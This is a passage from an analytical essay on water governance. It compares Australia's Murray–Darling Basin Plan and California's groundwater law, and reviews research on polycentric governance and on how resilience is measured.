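### A federal plan that the states carry out

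The federal parliament passed the Water Act in 2007. Parliament has no general power over rivers, so it relied partly on Australia's treaty obligations to protect wetlands and wildlife. The Act created the Murray–Darling Basin Authority, a federal agency, and required it to write a plan that would return water extraction to an environmentally sustainable level.

This was a smaller step towards centralized governance than it may sound. The federal water department's web page *Water Act Review* (DCCEEW, 2026) describes the Act as a framework for cooperation between the federal government and the basin states. The Act, as published on the Federal Register of Legislation (2025), still gives the Authority functions under the old interstate agreement. The Authority's chief executive, Andrew McConville, calls the resulting plan "a political compact between the 6 Basin governments" in the Murray–Darling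 Basin Authority's *2026 Murray–Darling Basin Plan Review* (2026).

The Basin Plan of 2012 introduced sustainable diversion limits, which are federal caps on the long-term average amount of water that people may take. Each area has its own limits for surface water and groundwater, as the Murray–Darling Basin Authority's *The SDL Assessment* explains. The states divide the water within these limits. They write detailed plans for their areas, submit them for federal accreditation, and continue to license irrigators.

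Meeting the limits meant taking water back from users. The Productivity Commission's *Murray-Darling Basin Plan* (2023) gives the main target as 2,750 gigalitres a year, about a fifth of consumptive use, with a further 450 to come from efficiency measures. (A gigalitre is a billion litres, or about 810 acre-feet.) In 2010 the Authority had proposed cuts of 3,000 to 4,000 gigalitres, and farmers in Griffith burned copies of the proposal. The federal government recovered most of the water by buying entitlements from willing irrigators and by paying for better channels and equipment in return for some of the water saved. It therefore spent a great deal of money as well as using its power to impose a total, and the Authority values the environmental water it now holds at $11 billion.

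The states could reduce the target by building projects that achieve the same environmental result with less water. For example, if a wetland fills naturally only when 50 gigalitres spill over the riverbank, but pumps and gates could fill it with 10, irrigators can keep the other 40. The states proposed a package of such offsets worth 605 gigalitres, and in 2018 the federal parliament accepted a further reduction of 70 for the northern basin. Together, these changes lowered the main target from 2,750 to 2,075 gigalitres a year.

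### Compliance, climate and the Royal Commission

A limit is useful only if somebody enforces it, and in 2017, during another drought, allegations of water theft exposed weak enforcement by the states. The New England Times' *Water watchdog pushes for Basin overhaul* (2026) traces the office of Inspector-General of Water Compliance, an independent federal watchdog, to those failures. The Plan was nine years old when the office formally came into being in 2021, a date given in the Murray–Darling Basin Authority's *MDBA Submission* to a review of its powers.

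South Australia set up a Royal Commission, a formal public inquiry, in response to the allegations. Its 736-page 2019 report made 111 findings and 44 recommendations. SBS's *Royal commission finds Murray-Darling Basin Authority 'acted unlawfully'* reports that the commission found the Authority had broken the law when it "completely ignored" climate projections in calculating how much water the basin could spare.

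A Royal Commission's findings lack the force of a court judgment, and South Australia stood to gain from larger cuts upstream. The inquiry also heard little of the federal side, because the federal government went to the High Court to keep its officials from having to testify. Still, the finding about climate points to a weakness of central planning. One agency applied the same assumptions across more than a million square kilometres, so an error about future rainfall would affect every limit at once. A shared cause that could disable all five water suppliers together poses the same problem. States acting alone might also have ignored climate change, but one state's error would not automatically have carried over to the others' limits.

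The commission objected to how the central authority had used its power, but it did not want to return control of the river to the states. It recommended that states impose uniform penalties on irrigators who break the rules, and it wanted limits with a better scientific basis.

### The 2023 amendments and the position in 2026

By 2023 the states were far behind on their offset projects, and governments had recovered little of the additional 450 gigalitres. In its interim report, the Productivity Commission said longer deadlines were necessary but not enough, and called for a new programme of water recovery. The federal parliament then passed the Restoring Our Rivers Act, which gave the states until the end of 2026 to finish their projects and extended the deadline for the 450 gigalitres to the end of 2027. The Act also allowed the federal government to buy water towards the 450-gigalitre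 target.

The Murray Darling Conservation Alliance (MDCA, 2023) doubted that this would be enough. Its submission argued that governments already had most of the powers they needed, yet policy remained stuck. It saw no reason to expect deadlines and powers to step in to change governments' behaviour without new incentives. This objection is awkward for supporters of central authority, who show what a higher body could do but say little about whether it will want to.

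The University of Melbourne's *The Murray–Darling Basin Plan Evaluation is out* (2025), the Authority's 2026 report and Beef Central's *Victorian Farmers call for Govt to rule out further water buybacks* (2026) give figures on the governments' progress.

| Commitment | Target, in gigalitres a year | Latest position |
|---|---|---|
| Main water recovery | 2,075, after both reductions | 2,069 recovered by 2025 |
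| State offset projects | Equivalent of 605 | 265 short, in a draft assessment of October 2026 |
| Additional recovery | 450 by the end of 2027 | 221.2 recovered by March 2026 |

The first row looks nearly complete only because the target assumes all the offset projects will work. If the draft assessment stands, those projects will count for 340 gigalitres instead of 605, and the main target will rise from 2,075 to 2,340. The Authority must give the federal minister its final figure by 31 December 2026, according to Country News' *Report indicates southern basin shortfall*.

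The governments disagree about who should make up the shortfall. South Australia wants it charged to New South Wales and Victoria, which failed to deliver major projects. The Victorian Government, in *The Murray-Darling Basin Authority is reviewing the Basin Plan* (2026), asks instead for a way to continue the unfinished ones. The Victorian Farmers Federation opposes any further water purchases. River operators often can't send enough water downstream to reach the floodplains without flooding private land, and removing these "constraints" requires the states' help. The federation has asked Victoria to withhold that help until the federal government rules out buying more water.

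The federal government can own the water and still depend on an upstream state to get it to a wetland. Country News' *MDBA launches review of basin plan* (2026) reports that McConville was disappointed by the slow progress on constraints. The University of Melbourne describes the ecological results as mixed. About 28 per cent of the water that people once diverted now goes to the environment, and decline has stopped at many sites, but sustained recovery has not yet happened across the basin.

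The Authority is also carrying out its first full review of the Plan. It published a discussion paper in February, received nearly 2,500 submissions by May, and has promised a final report by the end of the year (Murray–Darling Basin Authority, 2026). This time it is testing the limits against a hotter and drier climate, as Inside Water reports in *The Basin Plan review to test water limits against climate change*. The first results indicate that limits may be too generous in eight surface-water areas and three groundwater areas, according to the Australian Academy of Science's *AAS Basin Plan Review Submission* (2026). South Australia notes that the Authority's models now put the basin's natural outflow almost 2,000 gigalitres a year lower than before. That revision is nearly as large as all the water recovered under the main target.

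Some specialists think even the new methods are too weak. The peer-reviewed article *Research and institutional priorities for assessing hydroclimate risks* concludes that current ways of assessing climate risk are insufficient for robust adaptation. The change still shows that the Authority can correct a serious omission, although the correction came fourteen years after the Plan and seven years after the Royal Commission.

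A separate review of the Water Act is examining who should be responsible for what. Troy Grant, the Inspector-General, told it that previous reviews had repeatedly found fragmented governance and blurred accountability. South Australia points out, for example, that the Inspector-General does not oversee a state's water plans if the state fails to get federal accreditation for them. South Australia also wants to end a rule that can excuse a state for exceeding its water limit if the federal government has missed its own recovery target.

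The review's interim report appeared in November 2026. Conservationists quoted in the New England Times' *Basin review names urgent reforms* (2026) welcomed its support for making state governments more accountable. Bulling (2026), writing in *Water Act review* for the campaign group Environmental Justice Australia, complains that the report does not properly engage with the Royal Commission's findings on the original limits. The report leaves open how far the Inspector-General's role should extend. In the New England Times' *Water watchdog* (2026), Grant warns against narrowing the role, because problems often start with badly designed rules and unclear responsibilities, well before anyone breaks the law. The final report is due in February 2027.

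### California's local agencies and the threat behind them

California waited even longer to limit groundwater pumping across the state. Attempts to regulate it began in 1914, according to *Sustainable Groundwater Management in California*, the introduction to a 2020 research collection. The law required landowners above an aquifer to share it and cut back in proportion when water ran short. That gave them little reason to save water beforehand, since a neighbour could pump whatever they left. The state offered incentives for local planning but left most decisions to local bodies. The Los Angeles basins had their court settlements, and some other areas had special districts, but many basins had no limits on pumping.

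Before 2013, a group of 80 people with groundwater experience spent two years drafting advice for the state's water plan. They kept their recommendations modest because they expected powerful interests to oppose anything beyond suggested best practices.

The drought of 2012–16 changed the politics. Heavy pumping lowered the water table until wells in whole communities ran dry, and the land sank enough to damage infrastructure. Lawsuits over the state's duty to protect public waters added to the pressure. In September 2014 California adopted the Sustainable Groundwater Management Act, which works in stages:

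1. Local public bodies that deal with water or land use had to form groundwater sustainability agencies by June 2017.
2. The agencies had to write plans by 2020 or 2022, depending on the basin's priority.
3. Each basin then has twenty years to become sustainable. It must avoid "significant and unreasonable" falls in water levels or storage, sinking land, seawater intrusion, pollution and harm to connected rivers.
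4. If the local agencies fail, the State Water Resources Control Board can put the basin on probation and eventually impose its own plan.

The last stage is a state backstop, which lets higher government step in when local bodies fall short. California ranked all 515 basins and by 2019 required plans for 94, after excluding most of those that already had court settlements. The basins the Act covers account for 96 per cent of the groundwater pumped in the state.

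Local bodies formed 264 agencies by the deadline, and 190 of these consisted of a single existing body. More than half of the basins had several agencies, and some had as many as 22. *Sustainable Groundwater Management in California* attributes this partly to a wish to keep autonomy under new state powers and partly to distrust between neighbours. Although the Act was intended to make people manage each basin as a whole, it left many basins divided among several agencies, which then had to coordinate their plans. When the review appeared, it was unclear whether the state would enforce the Act.

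In 2023, state officials rejected the plans for six basins in the San Joaquin Valley, the centre of California's irrigated farming. The Board put the Tulare Lake basin on probation in April 2024 and the neighbouring Tule basin that September. Under probation, most pumpers must measure and report how much they take and pay the state $300 a well plus $20 for each acre-foot. If the local agencies still don't fix their plans, the Board can write an interim one. Agencies in the Kaweah and Kern basins improved their plans enough to avoid probation, which suggests that the threat of probation can be enough to get plans improved.

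The Kings County Farm Bureau sued over the Tulare Lake decision, arguing that the Board had exceeded its powers. A county judge suspended the reporting and the fees in the summer of 2024, and an appeals court overturned that injunction only in October 2025, so one lawsuit held up the state's first use of the backstop for more than a year. Basins have until 2040 or 2042 to become sustainable, so it is too soon in 2026 to judge whether the Act has worked.

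### Two readings of the same reforms

The two cases give little support to the idea that higher authority acts quickly. Almost ten years passed between California's Act and the first probation, about as long as West Basin's pumpers needed for their first cut. Australia's Plan came five years after the Water Act, and its limits took effect only in 2019. Both legislatures chose long timetables because they wanted local consent. Politicians may not want a central authority to impose a cut without agreement, even if it can.

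The other arguments for central authority are stronger. On one reading, dispersed authority was tried in both places and failed. Water users in California's basins could have agreed to limit pumping at any time, but in many basins they never did. The Murray–Darling states talked for most of a century and still let users take too much. Binding limits on total use came only after a higher government required them. This is good evidence against relying on voluntary local action alone, at least where users gain from overuse and can shift some of the harm onto others.

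Defenders of polycentric governance reply that both reforms kept the local bodies and added a level above them. Australian states still license irrigators, and Californian agencies still write their own plans. These defenders count the higher level as part of the polycentric system, as they do the Los Angeles courts, and on this reading it was the part that had been missing. In the talk reported by Maven's Notebook, Blomquist compared the court settlements in southern California to constitutions because they determine who belongs to a basin, who has a vote and what the members may decide. Any basin needs such a structure before it can manage its water, and the 2014 Act requires basins without one to build it.

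This reply suits California better than Australia. Many Californian basins had no working rules for the higher level to coordinate, so they were closer to open access than to polycentric governance. The Murray–Darling already had several independent governments, a long-standing agreement, a joint commission and, from 1995, a common cap, so it met the usual definition of a polycentric system, if only weakly. It is fairer to count it as a polycentric system that adapted too slowly than to reclassify it as fragmented because of its poor results.

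Federal management has also had failings. According to the Royal Commission, the federal government set limits without properly considering climate change. It also waited nine years to create a permanent compliance watchdog, and it credited the states in advance for projects that many of them did not finish. Farmers and small businesses told the Authority that water recovery had damaged their towns. The federal purchases came much closer to their target than the state projects did, but the two are hard to compare because buying water takes money and willing sellers, while the projects needed construction and the cooperation of landowners.

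California's ranking allows a better comparison because it left some basins just below the threshold for mandatory plans. If basins just above the threshold maintain their water levels better through the next drought, the mandate and the state backstop are probably the reason. Researchers could also compare basins that have one agency with similar basins that have several. *Sustainable Groundwater Management in California* suggests that fragmentation should make sustainability less likely, but treats this as a hypothesis for later research.

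Neither comparison tests central control, because local agencies still write the plans on both sides of each. To test it, a state would have to take over some basins completely while similar ones kept local control under the same threat. If the state-run basins recovered faster at a similar cost, that would favour the first reading, and if they did worse, the second. California may eventually provide such cases if the Board imposes its own plans. But the Board would take over the most troubled basins first, so researchers would need to compare each with a locally run basin that had been in equally bad shape.

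## The view that results depend on coordination and context

The Los Angeles basins and the Murray–Darling both had several connected authorities, yet the Los Angeles users stopped depleting their groundwater while the Murray–Darling governments adapted too slowly. The number of authorities would not have predicted which group would do better. Scholars who hold the third position therefore look less at how many authorities there are than at how they are linked and where they operate.

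### Carlisle and Gruby's model

Carlisle (2018), in *Governing Complexity*, presents a detailed model of this kind, which was developed with Rebecca Gruby and also published as a journal article in 2019. The model separates what makes a system polycentric from what makes it work. A system is polycentric if it has several overlapping centres with some autonomy and those centres take account of one another. These two attributes closely follow the 1961 definition.

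A system with both attributes may still perform badly. Carlisle and Gruby therefore add seven enabling conditions, drawn from earlier research, and link each to the benefits it most directly supports. The benefits are adaptive capacity, a good fit between the rules and the resource and its users, and a lower risk of failure.

| Enabling condition | Adaptive capacity | Good fit | Lower risk |
|---|---|---|---|
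| The centres use different rules. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Centres exist at several levels and across political boundaries. | | Yes | Yes |
| The centres' authority covers the whole area of the problem. | | Yes | |
| General rules and norms apply to all the centres. | Yes | | |
| The centres have ways to deliberate and learn from one another. | Yes | Yes | |
| People can hold decision-makers to account. | Yes | | |
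| There are formal and informal ways to resolve conflicts. | Yes | | |

Adaptive capacity has the longest list of conditions because centres must try different rules, find out how other centres' rules worked, and settle quarrels that would stop them cooperating. Carlisle cites da Silveira and Richards's (2013) study of China's Pearl River basin, which found that members had little incentive to cooperate and competed so intensely for resources that the system adapted poorly.

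Overlapping duties that may look like redundancy on paper can encourage people to do nothing when accountability is unclear. Lieberman (2011) studied the control of infectious disease in South Africa's Eastern Cape, where several bodies had the same tasks. Citizens could not tell which body to blame for a failure, so each had a reason to leave the work to the others.

Some of the conditions can conflict. Centres that learn from one another may all adopt the same rule, which reduces the variety that the first condition requires. The southern Californian basins that copied the Raymond settlement had this problem. Redundancy also requires that the centres not share a cause of failure, such as dependence on one river, but the model leaves this condition out.

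Carlisle and Gruby applied the model to a fishery in Palau, a Pacific island nation where two small northern states share a reef. Local communities once governed the fishing themselves. State and national officials later took on much of the decision-making, and outside organizations became involved. The system became more polycentric but did not work better, because the new centres gained authority at the expense of local users and traditional leaders. *Bringing Polycentric Systems into Focus for Environmental Governance* (Heikkila, Villamayor-Tomas and Garrick, 2018), an overview of the field, cites the case as evidence that relying heavily on government officials can weaken both fit and compliance.

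### What the systematic review found

Baldwin and colleagues studied why polycentric governance works well in some cases and badly in others. They searched a database of research articles for "polycentric governance" and found 283 published between 2006 and 2020. A further search for "polycentricity" in five journals brought the total to 302. They then removed book chapters, conference papers, predictive models and work without empirical evidence, which left 179 articles. Many of these only used polycentric governance to frame the topic or recommended it, so the researchers focused most closely on the 112 that examined how it worked.

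Most of the studies were qualitative case studies, usually of a single case and most often in Europe or North America. Only 33 stated explicit hypotheses or propositions. The reviewers tried to compare the studies by recording which causes and outcomes each had examined, but these were unclear in many articles and the field had no shared definitions, so they relied instead on the findings that researchers highlighted in their discussions and conclusions. The review's counts therefore show how often researchers reported an effect, which may differ from how often it occurs.

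About half of the studies assessed performance. Many found that polycentric arrangements improved adaptive capacity or the sustainable use of a resource, although the improvement was sometimes partial or depended on effective coordination. Others found the arrangements ineffective, badly adapted or harmful to outsiders. Nearly a dozen reported that polycentric governance gave people opportunities to experiment and learn, but at least five warned that this does not happen automatically. Several found greater resilience to shocks, in some cases only where the centres could coordinate and exchange information.

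Harms were common too. At least eight studies reported weak accountability, and others reported high transaction costs, the exclusion of marginalized groups or capture by powerful interests. No study directly tested the claim that a polycentric system accumulates successful adjustments it can draw on in later crises. Testing it would have required following a system for many years, which few of the studies did.

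The problem and the local setting accounted for some of the differences. Villamayor-Tomas (2018) found that polycentric governance in Spain's irrigation sector adapted better to changes in water conditions than to changes in energy prices. Aswani and colleagues (2017) thought that reforms that worked in Fiji would probably fail in the Solomon Islands or Vanuatu, where people hold land under different rules. But Baldwin and colleagues noticed that researchers often brought in context late, as an "ad-hoc explanation" for why a system had performed poorly. They concluded that the research documents both benefits and harms but cannot yet explain why a given case shows one or the other.

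### Comparing 29 river basins

Separate case studies are hard to add together when each measures different things. A European research project called Twin2Go, which ran from 2009 to 2011, tried to avoid this by using the same questionnaire for many river basins. (Baldwin and colleagues' review describes two of the resulting studies as being about forests, but the cases were river basins.)

According to Twin2Go's *Final Publishable Summary Report* (2011), more than a hundred experts supplied information on 29 cases in Europe, Latin America, Africa and Asia. If a river crossed a border, the case covered only one country's part of the basin. A questionnaire asked about governance, the social and natural setting, and performance, and for most questions the experts chose from a fixed set of scores. The researchers then tested hypotheses by comparing the cases qualitatively, running regressions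 and cross-tabulating the scores.

Pahl-Wostl and colleagues (2012), in *From applying panaceas to mastering complexity*, reported that regimes combining distributed power with effective coordination performed better in diverse settings and were better able to respond to climate change. The effect of a country's legal framework was weaker and varied more with context. Twin2Go found that access to safe drinking water and basic sanitation seemed to depend on a country's general development rather than on polycentric governance.

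In 2014 Pahl-Wostl and Knieper published a further analysis that distinguished polycentric regimes from fragmented and centralized ones. Knieper and Pahl-Wostl (2016), in *A Comparative Analysis of Water Governance, Water Management, and Environmental Performance*, describe the coding, which turns seven questionnaire items into three scores between 0 and 1:

- **Distribution of power** covers how responsibilities are divided, how centralized the regime is, and whether bodies have enough technical capacity and scale.
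- **Vertical coordination** covers links between levels of government and the involvement of local governments.
- **Horizontal coordination** covers links between authorities at the same level and how well a country's water laws fit together.

A polycentric regime scores well on all three. A fragmented regime has dispersed power but poor coordination, while a centralized one concentrates power. Baldwin and colleagues report that the cases with dispersed authority and effective coordination handled climate-related challenges better. Carlisle thinks the 2012 and 2014 studies suggest that polycentric regimes may adapt better than centralized ones.

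The 2016 study combined the three scores into one by averaging their mean and their minimum. Suppose a fragmented basin scores 0.9 for distributed power, 0.8 for vertical coordination and 0.1 for horizontal coordination. The mean is 0.6 and the minimum is 0.1, so the combined score is 0.35. A centralized basin with scores of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 also gets 0.35. A low combined score therefore doesn't show whether a basin has too little coordination or too few centres, and researchers can't use it to find out whether a well-coordinated central regime would do as well as a well-coordinated polycentric one.

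Knieper and Pahl-Wostl then looked for combinations of conditions that were sufficient for good water management, meaning that good management was present wherever the combination was. Since basins meet each condition to some degree, the test uses a measure called consistency. If *X* is a basin's score for the combination and *Y* is its score for good management, then

consistency = Σ min(*X*, *Y*) / Σ *X*.

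In this method, a combination scores only as high as its weakest condition. If two basins each have an *X* of 0.6 and management scores of 0.7 and 0.4, the first fits the claim fully and adds 0.6 to the numerator, while the second adds only 0.4. Consistency is then 1.0/1.2, or about 0.83, just above the study's threshold of 0.8.

The study again had 29 cases, after the researchers dropped one original case for lack of data and added the American part of the Rio Grande. Polycentric governance was sufficient for good management only when combined with high income and low corruption (consistency 0.88). The six basins that fitted this pattern were the Rhine in the Netherlands, the Thames, the Elbe in Germany, the Norrström in Sweden, the Upper Guadiana in Spain and the Rio Grande. Four others, including the Volga and the Tisza, had fairly good management without fitting it.

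Good management was not reliably associated with healthy rivers. How heavily people used a river was the best predictor of its condition, and low pressure from farming, settlement and altered flows was enough by itself for a good environmental state. The Okavango in Namibia, for example, was in good condition despite weak management, because people put little pressure on it. Countries often start to manage a river well only after they have damaged it, so these results need not mean that management is futile. Knieper and Pahl-Wostl recommend measuring how much a river improves or declines instead of comparing its condition at one moment.

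The 2012 study found that polycentric governance works in diverse settings, while the 2016 study found that it needs wealth and honest officials. These findings may differ because the first study measured performance broadly, including the response to climate change, and the second measured performance on practical tasks that cost money, such as monitoring water quality and responding to pollution.

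Together, these studies are better evidence for coordination than a collection of unrelated cases would be, but they do not independently confirm one another because they draw on largely the same basins and expert scores. Many of the experts judged both governance and performance, so an expert who admired a basin's institutions may have scored its results generously. This would make the link between governance and performance look stronger than it was.

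### Could any result disprove the theory?

A theory with enough enabling conditions can explain almost any result. If a fishery met all seven of Carlisle and Gruby's conditions and its stocks still collapsed, a supporter could blame the context, since Carlisle and Gruby warn that the conditions guarantee nothing and that innumerable contextual factors also matter. The supporter could also explain a fishery that thrived without any accountability by saying that accountability was not necessary there, because the model leaves open whether each condition is necessary or merely helpful.

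The number of possible combinations makes the problem worse. If each of the seven conditions is either present or absent, there are 2⁷, or 128, combinations, so 29 basins leave at least 99 of them without a case. Each additional contextual factor doubles the total. For this reason, Knieper and Pahl-Wostl limited each of their tests to four conditions, which produce only 16 combinations.

A related complaint is that nearly every real system has more than one centre, so "polycentric" may exclude almost nothing. Heikkila and colleagues reply that social scientists find the concepts of conflict and cooperation useful, even though these are also common and hard to define. They accept that researchers need repeatable measures of polycentric governance, and that treating it as simply present or absent hides large differences between systems.

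The best answer to the charge is to name the conditions before looking at the results. Knieper and Pahl-Wostl partly did this. They hypothesized that good water management, together with other factors, would be associated with a good river environment. The data did not support this, so at least some claims of this kind can fail. Their other hypothesis, that polycentric governance leads to good management "in combination with further context factors", was harder to disprove because it did not name the factors. They chose income, corruption and pressure on the river for the test, but almost any successful combination that included polycentric governance would have fitted the hypothesis as worded.

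The Palau study took its conditions from an existing model, which is better than inventing them to suit the case, but it applied them to a fishery that people already believed was in decline. The absence of some conditions there does not show that their absence caused the problem, because successful fisheries might lack them too. A stronger test would score the conditions in many places before a drought or a fall in fish stocks, and predict which places would change their rules in time. If places without ways to learn from one another adapted as quickly as places with them, there would be less reason to think that condition matters.

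Baldwin and colleagues found that researchers had not yet widely tested Carlisle and Gruby's model. Others have tried to make the claims about coordination more precise. *Enhancing the capacity of water governance to deal with complex management challenges* (Pahl-Wostl, Knieper and colleagues, 2020) offers a framework with explicit hypotheses that later comparisons can test. In a study of Morocco's Oum Er Rbia basin, Amarasinghe, Amarnath and colleagues divided polycentric governance into 22 elements and estimated how these affect the benefits rural people get from changes such as drip irrigation. Because their data came from the opinions of 178 people in one basin, they could not compare basins with and without a given element.

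A more recent comparison, *Successful water governance pathways across problem contexts*, covers 41 cases of either groundwater overuse by farms or surface water pollution. It identifies three combinations of conditions that led to success. Which of them worked depended on the type of problem, which supports the view that context matters. All three combinations included governance capacity, which is not one of Carlisle and Gruby's seven conditions. Carlisle and Gruby also chose to leave out contextual factors such as the high income and low corruption that mattered in the 2016 study. A researcher who scored only the seven conditions might therefore attribute results to good links between centres when they were due more to high income and low corruption.

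## Whether studies compared the right regimes and measured resilience

To test whether polycentric governance is more resilient, researchers have to study polycentric regimes and measure their resilience. But much of the cited evidence comes from single communities or from decentralization programmes, and much of the rest describes how well a regime was working at one moment.

### Evidence about something else

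Elinor Ostrom's Nobel lecture, *Beyond markets and states* (2010), is subtitled "Polycentric Governance of Complex Economic Systems", but her best-known evidence came from communities of herders, fishers and irrigators. In the lecture, she placed such self-organized efforts "within multilevel, polycentric systems". Readers can easily confuse a community with the system around it. According to *Polycentric Governance as a Practical Strategy for Balanced Policing*, scholars who discuss the usefulness of polycentricity usually focus on small, community-based resource systems.

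A village that has managed its forest for two centuries is good evidence that users can govern themselves, but because it has only one centre, it can't show whether several centres learn from one another or cover for one that fails. Villamayor-Tomas and Kimmich distinguish the two ideas in *Communities and Polycentricity*. Common-pool resource theory explains how users overcome the temptation to take too much, while polycentricity theory attributes success to a system's capacity to experiment and learn, so the first could be right even if the second is wrong.

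Nested institutions cause a similar confusion. Thiel found that researchers often equate polycentricity with Ostrom's eighth design principle, nested enterprises, and Carlisle notes that Ostrom herself sometimes used the two terms interchangeably. But a strict hierarchy is also nested, and every level below the top ministry carries out its orders, even bad ones.

Decentralization is harder to separate from polycentricity, because it only sometimes creates new centres of authority. Thiel describes a study by Andersson and Ostrom (2008) that examined links that could make decentralized regimes polycentric: how often resource users dealt with their local government, how much money the central government sent, and how much political pressure local people put on higher levels of government. These links helped explain how interested local governments were in managing natural resources. This is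 evidence that decentralization alone isn't enough, but a local government's interest in its forests doesn't measure how well the forests withstand drought.

Confusing polycentric governance with decentralization or community management can also make it look worse than it is. If a ministry gives councils the duty to protect forests but no money or power to do it, they will probably fail. That failure counts against decentralization but not against polycentric governance, because the councils were never independent centres. In Palau, Carlisle distinguished community management from polycentric governance, which is the only reason he could see that the fishery had moved from one to the other without working better.

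### Four questions for classifying a regime

Baldwin and colleagues list eight features that scholars have used to define polycentric governance, including overlapping authority and how cheaply centres can enter or leave the system. Four questions cover the core of the definition:

1. Are there several centres that make decisions?
2. Are they autonomous, so that each can decide some matters without another's permission?
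3. Do they adjust to one another?
4. Do they share some overarching rules?

A regime counts as polycentric here only if the answer to all four questions is yes. If the answer to the third is no, the regime is fragmented. *Polycentricity in the Water-Energy Nexus* (Villamayor-Tomas 2018) calls a regime that lacks only shared rules a "polycentric arrangement" and reserves "polycentric governance system" for regimes that also have shared rules.

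| Regime | Several centres? | Autonomous? | Adjust to one another? | Shared rules? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Village forest group | No | Yes | There is no other centre | Only the group's own | Community management |
| Farmer-run canal | No | Yes | There is no other centre | Only the farmers' own | Community management |
| Co-managed fishery | Yes, an agency and a fishers' association | Only if the agency cannot overrule the association on everything | Yes, by negotiating | Yes, fisheries law | Polycentric if the association has real powers |
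| Los Angeles basins | Yes, water districts, cities, companies and courts | Yes | Yes, through lawsuits, contracts and water purchases | Yes, state law and court judgments | Polycentric |
| Central agency with regional offices | No, the offices belong to one body | No | Only as headquarters directs | Yes, the agency's | Centralized governance |

The canal in the table is the simplest kind. *A Framework to Analyze the Robustness of Social-ecological Systems* (Anderies, Janssen and Ostrom, 2004) describes it as a small group of farmers with similar interests who meet once a year to decide how many days each will spend on repairs and how they will monitor one another's water use. The same people make the rules and live under them, so there is one centre. A river shared by a dozen such canals might still pass the test, so researchers have to say whether they are classifying the canal or the river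 before they cite results from either.

The fishery is the hardest case to classify, because an agency can consult a fishers' association for years without ever acting on its advice. Blomquist and Schröder suggest asking whether centres have overlapping powers only formally or also in practice. Researchers could check this by examining a season in which the association and the agency disagreed. Even then, autonomy is a matter of degree, so two careful researchers might classify the same fishery differently.

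### Four things "resilience" can mean

Researchers can measure resilience in at least four ways, and a regime may do well on one and badly on another.

The most familiar measure of resilience is speed of recovery, the time a harvest, water level or income takes to return to where it was before a shock. Measuring it requires a record that starts before the shock and continues until the recovery is complete. *Community Resilience to Climate Change* warns that the longer a community stays in a disturbed state after a disaster, the harder recovery becomes, until it may become impossible. It also warns that quick fixes can do harm in the long run, so the fastest recovery isn't always the best.

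Ecologists often define resilience differently, as how large a shock a system can absorb before it changes into a different kind of system. Suppose the water table in a coastal aquifer like West Basin stands ten feet above the sea and falls three feet each dry year. The aquifer can absorb three dry years in a row, but a fourth would let in seawater. That margin is easy to measure, but in a fishery or a forest, people may not know where the threshold is until they have crossed it, so researchers usually have to estimate it with a model.

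Anderies and colleagues preferred a third idea, robustness, which they took from engineering. A robust system keeps some desired characteristic despite disturbances. To measure robustness, a researcher chooses a characteristic and a disturbance, then records how much of the characteristic is lost for a given amount of disturbance. If rainfall falls by 40 per cent and the harvest by 10 per cent, the harvest is fairly robust to drought, but it may not be robust to other disturbances. Farmers who have run a canal well for generations may lose it when a new road lets young people leave for better jobs.

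Janssen, Anderies and Ostrom (2007), in *Robustness of social-ecological systems to spatial and temporal variability*, observe that many long-lived systems have adapted their institutions to the particular pattern of variability they have experienced. Taiwan's irrigation associations had long coped with floods and dry seasons, but this experience did not prepare them for a subsidy. Farmers paid fees to 17 local associations that looked after the smaller canals, while the government built and ran the larger works. In 1993 the government began paying the fees to help farmers whose incomes were falling behind. According to Anderies and colleagues, farmers then became much less willing to volunteer for work or attend to the canals, and maintenance declined steeply.

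Anyone who measures robustness also has to decide what the system includes. If a fishery collapses and the fishers find work in a factory, the fishery has failed but the town may be doing well. Anderies and colleagues say a whole system has collapsed only if both its social and its ecological parts have. They add that a society that survives by moving on to the next resource may have little capacity to adapt to the limits of the first one. West Basin's users protected their aquifer partly by drawing on the Colorado River, and whether that counts as resilience depends on whether the Colorado is part of the system.

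The fourth meaning is adaptive capacity. A researcher can list what affects a regime's ability to change its rules, such as who may change them, how many approvals a change needs and how much money is available, but the list may overstate what people will do with their powers. The alternative is to record how long the regime took to change its rules after conditions changed, and whether the new rules worked. This can be done only after something has gone wrong.

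An inventory can also make the argument circular. *Principle 7* (2015), a chapter in a book of principles for building resilience, covers the principle of promoting polycentric governance. A researcher who scored communities against those principles would give them points for having many centres, and would then find that communities with many centres score higher on resilience. According to the chapter's abstract, studies have been largely diagnostic, with little predictive power, and people lack an understanding of how to put polycentricity into practice.

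### Ten years under two regimes

Good average performance isn't the same as resilience, as a simple example shows. Regime A normally yields 100 units a year. A shock cuts its yield to 60, and it then recovers evenly over four years. Regime B normally yields 90, falls to 80 after the same shock and recovers evenly in one year. On a graph, the lost output is a triangle whose height is the fall and whose base is the recovery time:

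Loss for A = ½ × 40 × 4 = 80

Loss for B = ½ × 10 × 1 = 5

Over ten years with one shock, regime A produces 1,000 − 80 = 920 units and regime B produces 900 − 5 = 895. B is more resilient because it loses less and recovers sooner, but A produces more in total.

Anderies and colleagues expect this kind of trade-off. In engineering, a robust design usually gives up some peak performance to lose less when something goes wrong. Whether that is worthwhile depends partly on how often shocks occur. With *k* separate shocks in ten years, A produces 1,000 − 80*k* and B produces 900 − 5*k*, so A produces more only if there is at most one shock. With two shocks, B produces 890 and A produces 840.

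The choice between A and B also depends on what happens to people in the bad years. If families need 70 units a year to keep their farms, A leaves them short for the first year after the shock, while B never falls below 80. Families who could store grain or borrow might still prefer A, but others might lose their farms before A's extra output arrived.

Even "speed of recovery" is ambiguous here. Both regimes regain 10 units a year, and B recovers in a quarter of the time only because it had less to regain. A researcher who compared the rates would call the regimes equal, while one who compared the recovery times would conclude that B recovered faster.

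### Most studies are too short

A study that covered only two normal years would find that A produced 200 units and B 180, and might conclude that A was the better regime. If the same study began on the day of the shock, it would find 140 units for A and 175 for B, and it would end when A was only halfway through its recovery.

This is a serious problem because most of the studies Baldwin and colleagues reviewed were that short or shorter. If a severe drought has a 10 per cent chance of starting in any year, a two-year study has a 19 per cent chance of including the start of one (1 − 0.9²), and a ten-year study has a 65 per cent chance. Researchers can instead study a place that has just had a drought, but they then need records from before it. Thiel, who reviewed 36 papers on environmental governance, also concluded that detailed research on how polycentric governance affects robustness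 and resilience was missing.

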